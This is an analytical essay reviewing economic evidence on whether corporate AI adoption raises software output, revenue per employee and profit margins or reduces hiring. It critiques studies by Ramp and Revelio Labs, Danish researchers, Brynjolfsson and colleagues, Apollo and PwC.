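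Demirer, Musolff and Yang give good reason to doubt that writing more code with AI leads to a matching increase in released software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. After adopting all three kinds of AI tool, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, submitted 2.8 times as many batches of changes and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, which are packaged versions that others can install.

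In these data, pull requests rose by 150%, while releases rose by 30%, a fifth as much. If finished output also rose by a fifth as much as the 46% increase that He and colleagues found, it would rise by about 9%, barely above the 8.6% that the example firm would need. This calculation is rough because the two studies cover different developers and releases vary in size. Even so, a company could greatly increase its code changes and do little more than cover its AI bill.

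The simplest explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest on things like meetings, design and review. If AI halves only the coding time, the same work takes 34 hours, so the developer can produce at most 18% more. Teams face the same limit when only some members use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most of the tasks they studied, fewer than half of workers use AI.

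Demirer and colleagues estimate how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and large when one can easily replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25. In a simple one-stage version of their model, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, that gives:

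output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without more human effort raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a limit whatever the weights. That limit rises only if people do more of the later work or AI takes over that work too, as it partly did at the company He and colleagues studied.

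Evidence from inside companies supports this. According to Jellyfish, the software-analytics firm that supplied the data, a preliminary paper by Chen and Stratton covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies found faster coding but no significant rise in features shipped. O'Reilly describes a similar pattern in 28 million automated build-and-test runs recorded by the software company CircleCI. Developers were much busier on their separate working copies of the code, but the amount of work reaching the main version was flat or declining.

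### Whether customers want more

Extra output brings in revenue only if someone buys it. Demirer and colleagues studied new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has multiplied since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest audience.

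The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones. The data also leave out software that companies sell to other businesses or build for themselves, where much of the corporate AI spending goes. A business-software company can earn more from existing customers by adding features, without new downloads. The app-store result is therefore a reason for caution about consumer software, but it doesn't show whether AI pays off at a firm like ServiceNow.

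Falling prices can take away the gain even when customers buy more. At constant prices, the example firm needs 1.7% more output to keep its margin when it spends $2,068 per employee on AI. If competition forces it to cut its prices by 2% and its materials cost the same per unit, it needs 6.5% more output.

Lower prices also attract customers, and the effect on jobs depends on how much more they buy. Suppose AI raises output per employee by 10%. A firm that sells 4% more then needs about 5% fewer people, one that sells 10% more keeps the same headcount, and one that sells 15% more has to hire. Growth without hiring therefore requires demand to grow, but no faster than productivity. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, points out that demand for software has often grown faster than that. Better tools cut the labour needed for each program for decades, but demand outpaced productivity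 and the number of developers rose.

### Higher revenue or a smaller payroll

Some saved hours can't lead to extra sales. If AI helps the finance department close the accounts two days early, the firm has no more to sell than before. It can profit from the saved time only by paying for fewer hours or moving people to work that brings in revenue.

Cutting payroll is harder than it looks from the staff-cut formula, because AI saves each worker only a little time. If each user saves 2.2 hours a week, it takes 18 users to free up the hours of one full-time job, and those 18 people may have different skills. A growing firm can use the saved time more easily, by giving each person slightly more work and leaving a vacancy unfilled, but a firm with flat sales has to reorganise jobs before it can remove one.

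The best evidence on payroll comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on AI use to official employment records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Futurism reports that users saved an average of 3% of their time and that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains became higher pay. According to Imas's account of the study's 2026 update, 93% of workers at firms that provided both a chatbot and training had used AI at work, and 19% saved more than an hour a day.

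Those savings barely showed up in the employment records. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and their estimates rule out effects above 2%. Employment and total pay changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks, some of which involved checking AI's work or fitting AI into existing routines.

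The study doesn't measure output or profit, so some of the saved time could have produced extra sales without changing anyone's hours or pay. It also can't rule out a 1.7% fall in paid hours, the size of staff cut that would pay for $2,068 of AI. But its results make large payroll savings from chatbots by the end of 2024 unlikely. Coding agents came into wide use only after that, and most of the spending per employee that companies now report also came later.

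## Do firms that spend more on AI hire fewer people?

Newer studies follow firms for longer than Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study did, but their results conflict. This is partly because firms choose whether and when to buy AI, and whatever makes them buy it may also change their hiring.

### Why non-adopters are a poor comparison

Firms that pay for AI would probably grow faster than firms that don't, even if AI had no effect on hiring. *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs, found that median headcount growth was 6.0% in the year before firms adopted AI, against 1.6% at firms that never adopted it. If both groups kept growing at those rates for two years, adopters' headcount would rise by almost 9% relative to that of non-adopters.

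The two groups also differed in other ways. Venture capital funds had invested in 34% of adopters and 9.5% of the others, and adopters employed more engineers and paid higher salaries. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use, found that the earliest adopters among US-listed companies were bigger and more highly valued than average.

The bias can also run the other way. Some firms seem to have laid off workers recently to free up cash for AI investment, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. These firms would show rising AI spending and falling headcount even if AI had not taken over any of the work.

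### How difference-in-differences works

Economists usually deal with this problem by comparing how much two groups change instead of how large they are. Suppose firms that buy AI grow from 100 employees to 112 in a year, while a comparison group grows from 100 to 108. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives an estimate that AI added four employees. The estimate is correct only if the adopters would also have grown to 108 without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups grew at the same rate before the adopters bought AI.

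Firms start paying for AI in different months, so Kharazian and colleagues compare earlier adopters with later ones. For example, they compare a firm that started in January 2024 with firms that started later, using only the months before those firms started. Later adopters are a better comparison group because they are also the sort of firm that buys AI, and in the year before adoption, headcount followed nearly the same path in both groups.

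Older versions of the method also compared new adopters with firms that had already adopted AI. If AI raises headcount gradually, those earlier adopters are still growing because of it, so the comparison hides part of the effect. The newer method, by the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna, leaves earlier adopters out of the comparison group.

### What Ramp and Revelio Labs found

The study links payments on Ramp to employment histories that Revelio Labs builds from public online profiles. It covers 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI, a rule that excludes one-off experiments. Of these firms, 5,633 adopted AI and 15,926 never did.

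The researchers ranked the adopters by their early monthly spending:

early AI spending per employee = total AI spending in the first three months / (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

Firms in the top third are high-intensity adopters, and the rest are low-intensity. After exclusions, there are 1,664 high-intensity and 3,969 low-intensity firms. The researchers compared each group only with later adopters of the same intensity and adjusted for differences between sectors.

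Over the first two years, headcount averaged 10.2% higher at high-intensity adopters than at the comparison firms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 15%. Entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Headcount in sales, administration, engineering and customer service grew by 6% to 10%.

Headcount at low-intensity adopters was 0.6% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so these firms grew about as fast as later adopters. Their median growth in the year before adoption was 5.4%. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) incorrectly took the result to mean that they didn't grow.

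The result for low-intensity adopters depends heavily on the comparison group. They appear to have gained 6.5% relative to firms that never adopted, but the two groups were already on different paths in all 11 earlier months that the researchers checked.

The gap for high-intensity adopters widened over time:

| Months after adoption | Headcount compared with later adopters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% higher |
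| 3 | 2% higher |
| 6 | 7% higher |
| 12 | 21% higher |
| 18 | 32% higher |
| 24 | 57% higher |

The headline 10.2% is therefore an average over the whole period, although Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* presents it as firms' growth over the full two years. The average is closer to the early figures, probably because many more firms contribute to them.

The 57% figure is much less reliable because it compares firms with others that adopted at least two years later, and there are few of those. Firms that waited two extra years may also differ more from early adopters than firms that waited two extra months.

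### Whether AI caused the hiring

High-intensity adopters spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month at the start, or about $400 a year. That is a fifth of the Atlanta Fed survey's mean for 2026 and far below the $7,400 a month at Ramp's top 1% of firms. The result is therefore weak evidence about hiring at firms that spend thousands of dollars per employee.

The spending is also small compared with the hiring. High-intensity adopters had 27 employees on average, so at $33.67 per employee a month, a firm of that size would spend about $11,000 a year on AI. A 10.2% rise in headcount would add nearly three people, with salaries of around $350,000 a year. It therefore seems more likely that much of the hiring came from money and plans the firms already had, although AI spending rose after the first three months and a good tool can be worth far more than it costs.

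Kharazian's explanation is that AI lets a small firm do work that once required a dedicated engineering or finance team, so the firm can enter new lines of business and hire people to run them. This is plausible, but the study has no data on new products or sales to test it.

The intensity measure also tends to be higher for small firms. A firm with five employees that spends the minimum $100 a month spends $20 per employee, while a firm with 200 employees spends 50 cents. A firm that hires quickly in its first three months will buy more subscriptions, but the formula divides their cost by its old headcount, which makes the firm more likely to end up in the top third. The gap after three months was only 2%, so this can't directly explain much of the result, but firms that hire fast in one quarter often keep doing so.

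Differences in growth before adoption are another reason for doubt. High-intensity adopters showed a statistically significant difference from the comparison group in 3 of the 11 months before adoption. Chance alone would produce such a difference in about one month in 20. Low-intensity adopters showed no significant difference in any of the 11 months.

The information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms, gained 13.4% and passed all 11 checks. This is the study's best evidence for a real effect. No other sector had a statistically significant gain, and the estimates for finance, industry and consumer services were slightly negative.

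Even if a firm's hiring looked perfectly ordinary before it adopted AI, a growth plan could have started at the same time as the AI spending. Suppose a startup raises $10 million in March, buys coding agents in April and hires ten people by December. Its earlier headcount would look ordinary, and the method would attribute all ten jobs to AI. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* similarly notes that many of these firms are startups under pressure to grow. The researchers also found that the hiring was broad, with no strong link between how exposed a job was to AI and how much it grew, which fits this explanation.

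A useful test would be to repeat the analysis with other software that growing firms buy, such as payroll or sales systems. If headcount also rises by 10% after a firm buys a payroll system, the AI result probably reflects growth that would have happened anyway.

Kharazian's (2026) newsletter headline, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, is therefore too strong. The study is good evidence against the idea that early adopters generally cut staff, but it can't establish that AI made them grow or that jobs didn't disappear elsewhere. For example, an adopter that wins customers from a rival may hire ten people while the rival lets ten go.

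The study also has no data on revenue, so its headcount result can't be used as evidence about productivity. If headcount rose 10%, for example, revenue per employee would have gone up if sales rose 20% but down if sales rose 5%.

### Where AI does replace work

Firms can hire more employees while using AI to replace other paid work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp data to study firms' spending on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers on these sites in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, spent nothing on them three years later.

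To estimate how far AI replaced freelancers, Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance sites in 2022. Firms with a share of at least 75% spent about three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. For firms with a share of 50% to 75%, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

The three-cent estimate is probably too low. Stevens chose the most exposed firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, and firms with an unusually high share in one quarter tend to have a lower one later, with or without AI. Their share was also significantly different in late 2021, which suggests it was already changing. The data also leave out the cost of running AI systems and the pay of the engineers who build them. Stevens's other estimates for the same group, a 15-point fall in the freelance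 share and a 0.8-point rise in the AI share, imply about five cents.

Freelance sites are also a small and unusual part of the labour market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that most of their work consists of short contracts with individuals, so the results may not apply to teams inside firms. A firm can stop buying translations from a freelancer more easily than it can remove translation from the job of an employee who also does other things.

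Replacing freelancers affects a firm's accounts differently from avoiding new hires. Freelancers aren't on the payroll, so their cost is part of m in the margin formula. If the example firm replaces $1 million of freelance work with AI that costs $30,000 to $300,000, its profit rises by $700,000 to $970,000 and its margin by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Its headcount and revenue per employee don't change.

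In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify the employees who built AI systems at each firm. They then determined what those systems did and matched those functions to the tasks in other employees' jobs. Firms' demand fell for occupations that were more exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do more of their tasks. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's staff by about 14.5% over five years.

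That loss was smaller when AI affected only a few of the occupation's tasks. An employee who no longer files expense reports can spend the time on other work and become more valuable. When AI can do a bit of everything in the job, the employee has less other work to switch to. A one-standard-deviation rise in how concentrated the exposure was in a few tasks raised the occupation's share by about 7.5%.

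Firms that adopted AI also grew, which offset much of the remaining loss. To separate the effect of AI from that of growth plans, Hampole and colleagues looked at which universities each firm had traditionally hired from. If those universities produced more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, whatever its prospects. This is a stronger design than comparing early and late buyers, provided the universities didn't also help the firm grow in other ways.

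Murray reports in *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market* that firms that greatly increased their AI use had about 6% more employment growth and 9.5% more sales growth over five years. These firms hired more people, but fewer for each extra dollar of sales. Nearly all of this happened before generative AI and at firms with their own AI specialists, so firms that only buy subscriptions may see different results.

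### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence that AI reduces hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs.

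Older workers show no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the losses were greatest in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. Total employment at the firms in the data still rose by 6%, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the staff. This is compatible with the Yale Budget Lab's October finding of no clear link between AI and overall employment, reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

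Critics have proposed several other causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap hardly changed. The gap has also kept widening since rates started to fall.

Lambert and Schindler blame remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Accounting for remote work removes much of the link between AI and junior hiring in their data, which come from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same approach with payroll data and still found the link. The results may differ because of the data or because the teams define junior employees differently, but nobody has settled which.

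Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Jobs that AI can do often require a degree, so a weak market for graduates would look much like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn in school. Both readings are reasonable, so the effect of AI could be anything from the full gap to little or nothing.

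The occupations most exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. Young workers' position fell 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level.

The gap is smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with 13.2 in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is above 20 points in both. Young people in those industries have clearly fared badly, but how much of that is due to AI is still uncertain.

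This research can't show whether the firms that spend on AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. ADP removes firms' names from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match firms to their AI spending. That is one reason their finding and a 12% rise in entry-level headcount at Ramp's high-intensity adopters can both be true. Another is that ADP's sample has disproportionately many large firms, whereas the high-intensity adopters are small. Entry-level jobs could grow at a few hundred startups while shrinking across the much larger firms that employ most graduates.

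### Newer studies of firms

Several studies have since compared adopters with non-adopters directly and found that adopters hire less. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, linked an official Danish survey on technology use to monthly wage records. They estimated each firm's growth path from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm departed from it. By late 2025, firms that had started using AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below their path than non-adopters had.

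The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment was about 15% below trend. They hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. Among adopters, employment was 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in other occupations. A general slowdown can't easily explain that pattern, so this is the strongest evidence so far that some firms avoid hiring because of AI.

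A firm can fall below its earlier growth path while still adding staff. For example, a firm whose headcount grows 10% a year and then slows to 6% is about 10% below its old path after three years, yet has 19% more staff. If adopters were growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, some slowdown was likely anyway. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may decide on AI and staffing as part of the same strategy.

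*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) studied publicly listed companies around the world. It counted a company as an adopter if it described using AI in two consecutive quarterly calls with investors, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector. Since ChatGPT's launch, adopters' headcount has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the matched companies. Over the full period from 2010, the slowdown was clearest at mid-sized companies. However, a company that already plans to restrain hiring has a good reason to talk to investors about AI, and matching can't fully correct for that.

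The results for junior staff are also mixed. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum tracked 285,000 firms and classed a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to introduce AI. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World.

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) examined foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, using data from 41 countries. These branches often get AI because head office has bought it, so the timing should depend less on their own hiring plans. The share of junior staff fell, mainly because the branches added senior employees. Total employment seems to have grown modestly.

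The conflict with Ramp's result may partly reflect real differences between firms. A venture-backed software firm in the US can use AI to build more products and hire people to sell them, while a small Danish firm with a fixed set of customers may leave a vacancy unfilled. The studies also define adoption differently. Ramp's high-intensity group includes only the third of paying firms that spent the most per employee, whereas the Danish survey counts any firm that reported using AI.

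### How to detect headcount-free growth

The headcount results can't establish that AI produces growth without hiring, because that also requires revenue data. Suppose AI adopters have 5% fewer employees than similar firms. If their revenue is also 5% lower, they are just smaller. If their revenue is the same, they have replaced some of their staff, and if it is higher, that would be some evidence for the claim. A good study would estimate the effect of AI on both revenue and headcount at the same firms over the same months, with revenue adjusted for prices. Rice and Guerrini track both, but they don't know how much each company spent on AI.

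The study would also need to count contractors and other work bought from outside, and to treat acquisitions separately.

Random assignment would be the best way to separate the effect of AI on hiring from the effect of a firm's growth plans. A company with 200 similar branches could give AI tools to half of them and compare sales and staffing two years later. Randomising individual employees, as Dillon and colleagues did, is less useful here because managers set headcount for whole teams. Where an experiment isn't possible, researchers could use a factor that changes the cost of AI but not a firm's prospects, as Hampole and colleagues did with universities. They should at least collect data on each firm's hiring budget and recent fundraising from before it bought AI.

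To find out whether AI changes total employment, researchers would also have to follow the competitors of firms that adopt it. Comparing whole local markets or industries that use more AI with those that use less would show whether jobs only moved between firms.

Finally, the study would have to be large. At the example firm, a 1.7% staff cut would pay for $2,068 of AI per employee, but the Ramp and Revelio Labs study could reliably detect only differences of about 6% among high-intensity adopters. Detecting 1.7% would take roughly 13 times as many firms. For low-intensity adopters, the confidence interval for the change in headcount runs from a 3.7% fall to a 2.6% rise. These firms spent about $33 per employee a year on AI, which a 0.03% staff cut would cover, so AI could have paid for itself many times over through staff cuts too small for the study to detect.

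## Do revenue per employee and profit margins rise at firms that use AI?

The most widely quoted figures on AI and company profits show little gain outside the largest technology companies. Torsten Slok of Apollo compares the seven largest US technology companies with the rest of the S&P 500. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, profit margins rose from about 15% to 25% at the seven and stayed near 10% at the other companies, according to *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026).

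Slok updated the comparison on 24 October. By then the margins of the seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) were approaching 30%, while those of the others were still close to 10%, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*. Neither article specifies whether these are operating or net margins.

The results are similar within individual industries. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) found margins stuck near 6% at consumer staples companies and near 8% at consumer discretionary companies. Energy and materials companies had lost most of the gains they made in 2022 and 2023. The few real improvements looked like an ordinary recovery. Slok concluded that AI had so far raised margins at companies that sell it but not at companies that buy it.

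Slok's figures for revenue per employee are harder to use. In June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (2026) put revenue per employee at about $270,000 for the seven technology giants, up 20% since the start of 2023, and at $122,000 for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, down 14%. The $270,000 makes sense only as a quarterly figure, equivalent to about $1.1 million a year. Data in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* imply that a typical S&P 500 company takes in about $560,000 per employee a year, which is twice what the giants would take in if the $270,000 were annual. Slok's October chart also adjusts for inflation, as Radar Digital notes, so published values for the same seven companies can differ widely depending on the period and the prices used.

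### What the comparison can't show

The seven companies' results are weak evidence of how AI affects the firms that use it, because several of them sell AI or the computing behind it. Their purchases from one another also temporarily raise their combined profit. Suppose Microsoft buys $10 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $3 billion to make, and spreads the cost over five years. In the first year, Nvidia records $7 billion of profit but Microsoft deducts only $2 billion, so their combined profit rises by $5 billion even if the chips earn nothing. Microsoft deducts the other $8 billion over the next four years, so the boost lasts only as long as such purchases keep growing. Capital spending is large at these companies. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned a combined total of roughly $500 billion for 2026, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*.

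The flat margin of the S&P 493 is more relevant, but it averages heavy users of AI with companies that barely use it. In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their business, and about two-thirds of those were technology companies, so deep users outside technology made up only about 4% of the index. If those companies were of average size and each had raised its margin by 10 percentage points, the overall margin of the S&P 493 would have risen by about 0.4 points, which few people would notice on a chart.

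Other changes, such as tariffs, can easily hide an effect of that size. Yardeni Research (2025) notes that companies can either pass tariffs on to customers and risk losing sales, or absorb them and accept lower margins. If a tariff adds $3 million to the example firm's costs and the firm absorbs it, the margin falls from 10% to 9%. If the firm raises its prices to cover the $3 million and loses no customers, the margin falls only to 9.9%, and revenue per employee rises by 1% without any gain in productivity.

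Interest rates also affect net margins. If the example firm has $100 million of debt and refinances it at 7% instead of 4%, it pays $3 million more in interest, or 1% of its revenue. Apollo (2026) cites higher borrowing costs as a burden on financially weaker companies and reports no sign that AI is helping. Health care margins have halved since 2015, by Slok's figures, and most of that period came before companies could buy generative AI. A decline that large could hide a modest gain from AI.

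Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* therefore goes too far when its summary says AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" to the rest of corporate America. The charts are good evidence against a large and widespread rise in margins, but they are compatible with a small gain at many companies or a large gain at a few.

Slok expects some payoff eventually. In June, he argued that software companies can add AI to their products almost immediately, but hospitals, banks, manufacturers and many others must first redesign their processes and sort out their data. He warned that share prices would suffer if the gains took five years instead of five months.

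Ricoh, a digital services company, experienced such a delay when it used AI to process insurance claims, a case that Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School described to Rogelberg. Ricoh paid consultants about $500,000, plus $200,000 a month in AI fees, and reduced the staff only from 44 to 39. The fees alone come to $2.4 million a year, or $480,000 for each job removed. The work cost three times as much as it would have by hand, but the division eventually tripled its productivity. Whether the project looks like a success therefore depends on whether a study measures its costs in the early months or its output a few years later.

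### Results from individual S&P 500 companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* scores 510 companies separately on their AI use from 2016 to 2025, which avoids the problem of averaging. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report to the SEC and had a language model rate the company from 1 to 5. A 1 means no sign of AI use, a 3 means AI in particular products or processes, and a 5 means AI throughout the business. For 2024, Meta scored 5, FedEx 4 and Best Buy 2. The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

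Companies have good reason to be accurate in these reports because misleading investors in them is illegal. The scores also match other data fairly well. Across industries, their correlation with the share of Ramp's customers that paid for AI in 2025 was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the scores reflect what a company writes about AI, not what it spends per employee. They are also meant to measure AI built into a company's operations, so they can miss benefits from ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

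The study compared each company with itself over time and with other companies in the same year. Outside the technology sector, companies in the early stages of using AI (scores of 2 or 3) had about 4% lower revenue per employee than companies that reported not using it. At companies with scores of 4 or 5, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

AI may still have had an effect. For companies that scored 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% lower revenue per employee to 7% higher. The example firm needs only a 1.7% gain to keep its margin when it spends $2,068 per employee on AI, so the study could have missed a gain four times that size. The 4% deficit at early users is also hard to interpret, because companies whose staff are already less productive may find AI more attractive.

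Outside technology, net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at companies with a score of 3 than at companies that reported no AI use, but 12.6 points higher at companies with a score of 5. The researchers call this a J-curve, in which a company first pays for data systems, new software and retraining, and profits only once they work properly. When they compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the lower margin at a score of 3 was no longer statistically significant, but the difference at a score of 5 grew to 15 points.

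A gain of that size is hard to believe, because deep use of AI would roughly double the average margin in the data, which is 12%. Labour savings can't explain it. In the margin formula, AI saves labour by raising revenue per employee, which did not measurably change. Even a 7% rise in revenue per employee would cut the example firm's pay bill only from 40% of revenue to 37.4%, adding 2.6 points to its margin. The other 10 points would have to come from lower pay, cheaper purchases, or things like tax and interest that affect net margins. The deep users outside technology also had about 20% more employees, so they are not examples of growth without new hiring.

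A few unusual companies could explain the result. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score, and the data include a company that lost more than eight times its revenue in one year. A company recovering from such a loss would show a very large rise in margin whether or not it used AI. In a similar analysis of stock-market value, the researchers found that two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, had distorted the result.

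The estimate for technology companies is more plausible. Those with a score of 5 had margins about 5 percentage points higher than those that reported no AI use, or 2.6 points higher when compared within sectors. But some of these companies sell AI, and profitable companies can more easily afford to adopt it. The researchers describe all their results as correlations, not effects of AI.

### Whether productive firms adopt AI first

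Data from OpenAI support the idea that success leads firms to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI*, by OpenAI staff and academics, linked organisations' ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of US-listed companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2,275 million of revenue in 2024, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and $210 million. Dividing the medians gives roughly $775,000 of revenue per employee for adopters and $494,000 for non-adopters.

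Industry and size explain part of that gap, but after the researchers adjusted for both, companies with higher revenue per employee in an earlier year were still more likely to adopt AI. By 2021, before ChatGPT was released, adopters had also built up more spending on research and on general organisation, such as management and sales. A company that was already well run in 2021 would probably have done better than average in 2025 even without AI.

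The study describes which companies adopt ChatGPT and how their staff use it. Adopters have higher revenue per employee, but the study doesn't estimate how revenue or profit changed after adoption, so simply comparing adopters with other companies doesn't show that AI raised either one.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and reports that estimated productivity effects are positive on average but limited. Estimates vary a lot, and Castellacci argues that this is partly because a single firm uses AI for several purposes. Only four of the 44 studies recorded what the AI was for. The best outcome to measure depends on that purpose. A tool that reduces waste should raise the profit margin but may leave revenue per employee unchanged. A tool that helps salespeople should raise revenue first, and one that speeds up research may raise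 neither for years.

The choice of output measure can reverse the result. Yu and Li (2026), in *From Clerks to Agentic AI*, counted AI-related terms in the annual reports of five large US financial companies. As a company wrote more about AI, its revenue per employee tended to fall, but the client money it managed per employee tended to rise. Five companies are too few to support conclusions about AI, but both results can be true at once. Suppose each employee manages $100 million for a 0.5% fee, which brings in $500,000. If that becomes $120 million at 0.4%, the employee manages 20% more money but brings in only $480,000. Managed money is an imperfect measure of output because it also grows when share prices rise.

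### Ramp's fast-growing AI spenders

Two widely quoted results look much better for AI. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) found that the top quarter of AI spenders among Ramp's customers more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, growing about 25% a year. Revenue at businesses that spent nothing on AI grew 15% over the same period, or less than 5% a year. Ramp says the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT came out.

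The similar earlier growth is reassuring, but as with hiring, heavy AI spending can still result from later growth. A firm that launches a popular product may take on staff, buy each of them an AI subscription and end up among the biggest spenders, even if AI contributed nothing to its growth. To rule this out, Ramp would have to rank firms by what they spent on AI before their growth diverged, as it did for headcount in its later study with Revelio Labs. Ramp doesn't specify in the spending report when it measured AI spending, or whether it ranked firms by total spending or by spending per employee. If it used total spending, larger and faster-growing firms would tend to rank higher because they have more employees to buy AI for.

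The report also gives no headcount for these firms, and the study with Revelio Labs found faster hiring at heavy spenders, so their revenue per employee may not have risen. The report gives no profit figures either, and many of Ramp's heaviest spenders are venture-backed firms, which often accept losses to grow.

Inflation accounts for a much larger share of the non-spenders' growth than of the top quarter's. If prices rose 3% a year, the non-spenders' 15% growth over the three years was about 5% in real terms, while the top quarter's was still more than 80%. Inflation can't explain a gap that large, so something else set the top quarter apart, but these figures don't show whether it was AI.

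### Why exposure to AI is not use of AI

The other favourable result comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that productivity growth is 40% higher at the companies most exposed to AI than at the least exposed. PwC measures productivity as operating revenue divided by headcount (*2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer Methodology*, 2026).

Revenue per employee rose 33.5% between 2018 and 2025 in the quarter of companies most exposed to AI, and 24.0% in the least exposed quarter. The first growth rate is 40% higher than the second, but if two companies had started level in 2018 and grown at those rates, the first would have only 7.7% more revenue per employee in 2025. Measured from 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the gap is about 5%.

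Exposure here means how much of the work in a company's industry AI could do. PwC gives every company its industry's score regardless of how much AI the company uses, so even an insurer that bans AI counts as highly exposed. Yet *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that fewer than 9% of insurers had AI in production in 2025, and none had deeply integrated it.

PwC's result is therefore a comparison between industries, which differ in many other ways, including the prices of what they sell. Mining is among the industries least exposed to AI, and when commodity prices fall, a mine's revenue per employee falls even if it produces as much as before. Slok's figures show US energy and materials margins dropping back after 2022 and 2023, which is consistent with falling commodity prices. A fairer test would compare firms in the same industry, such as insurers that use AI heavily and insurers that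 hardly use it.

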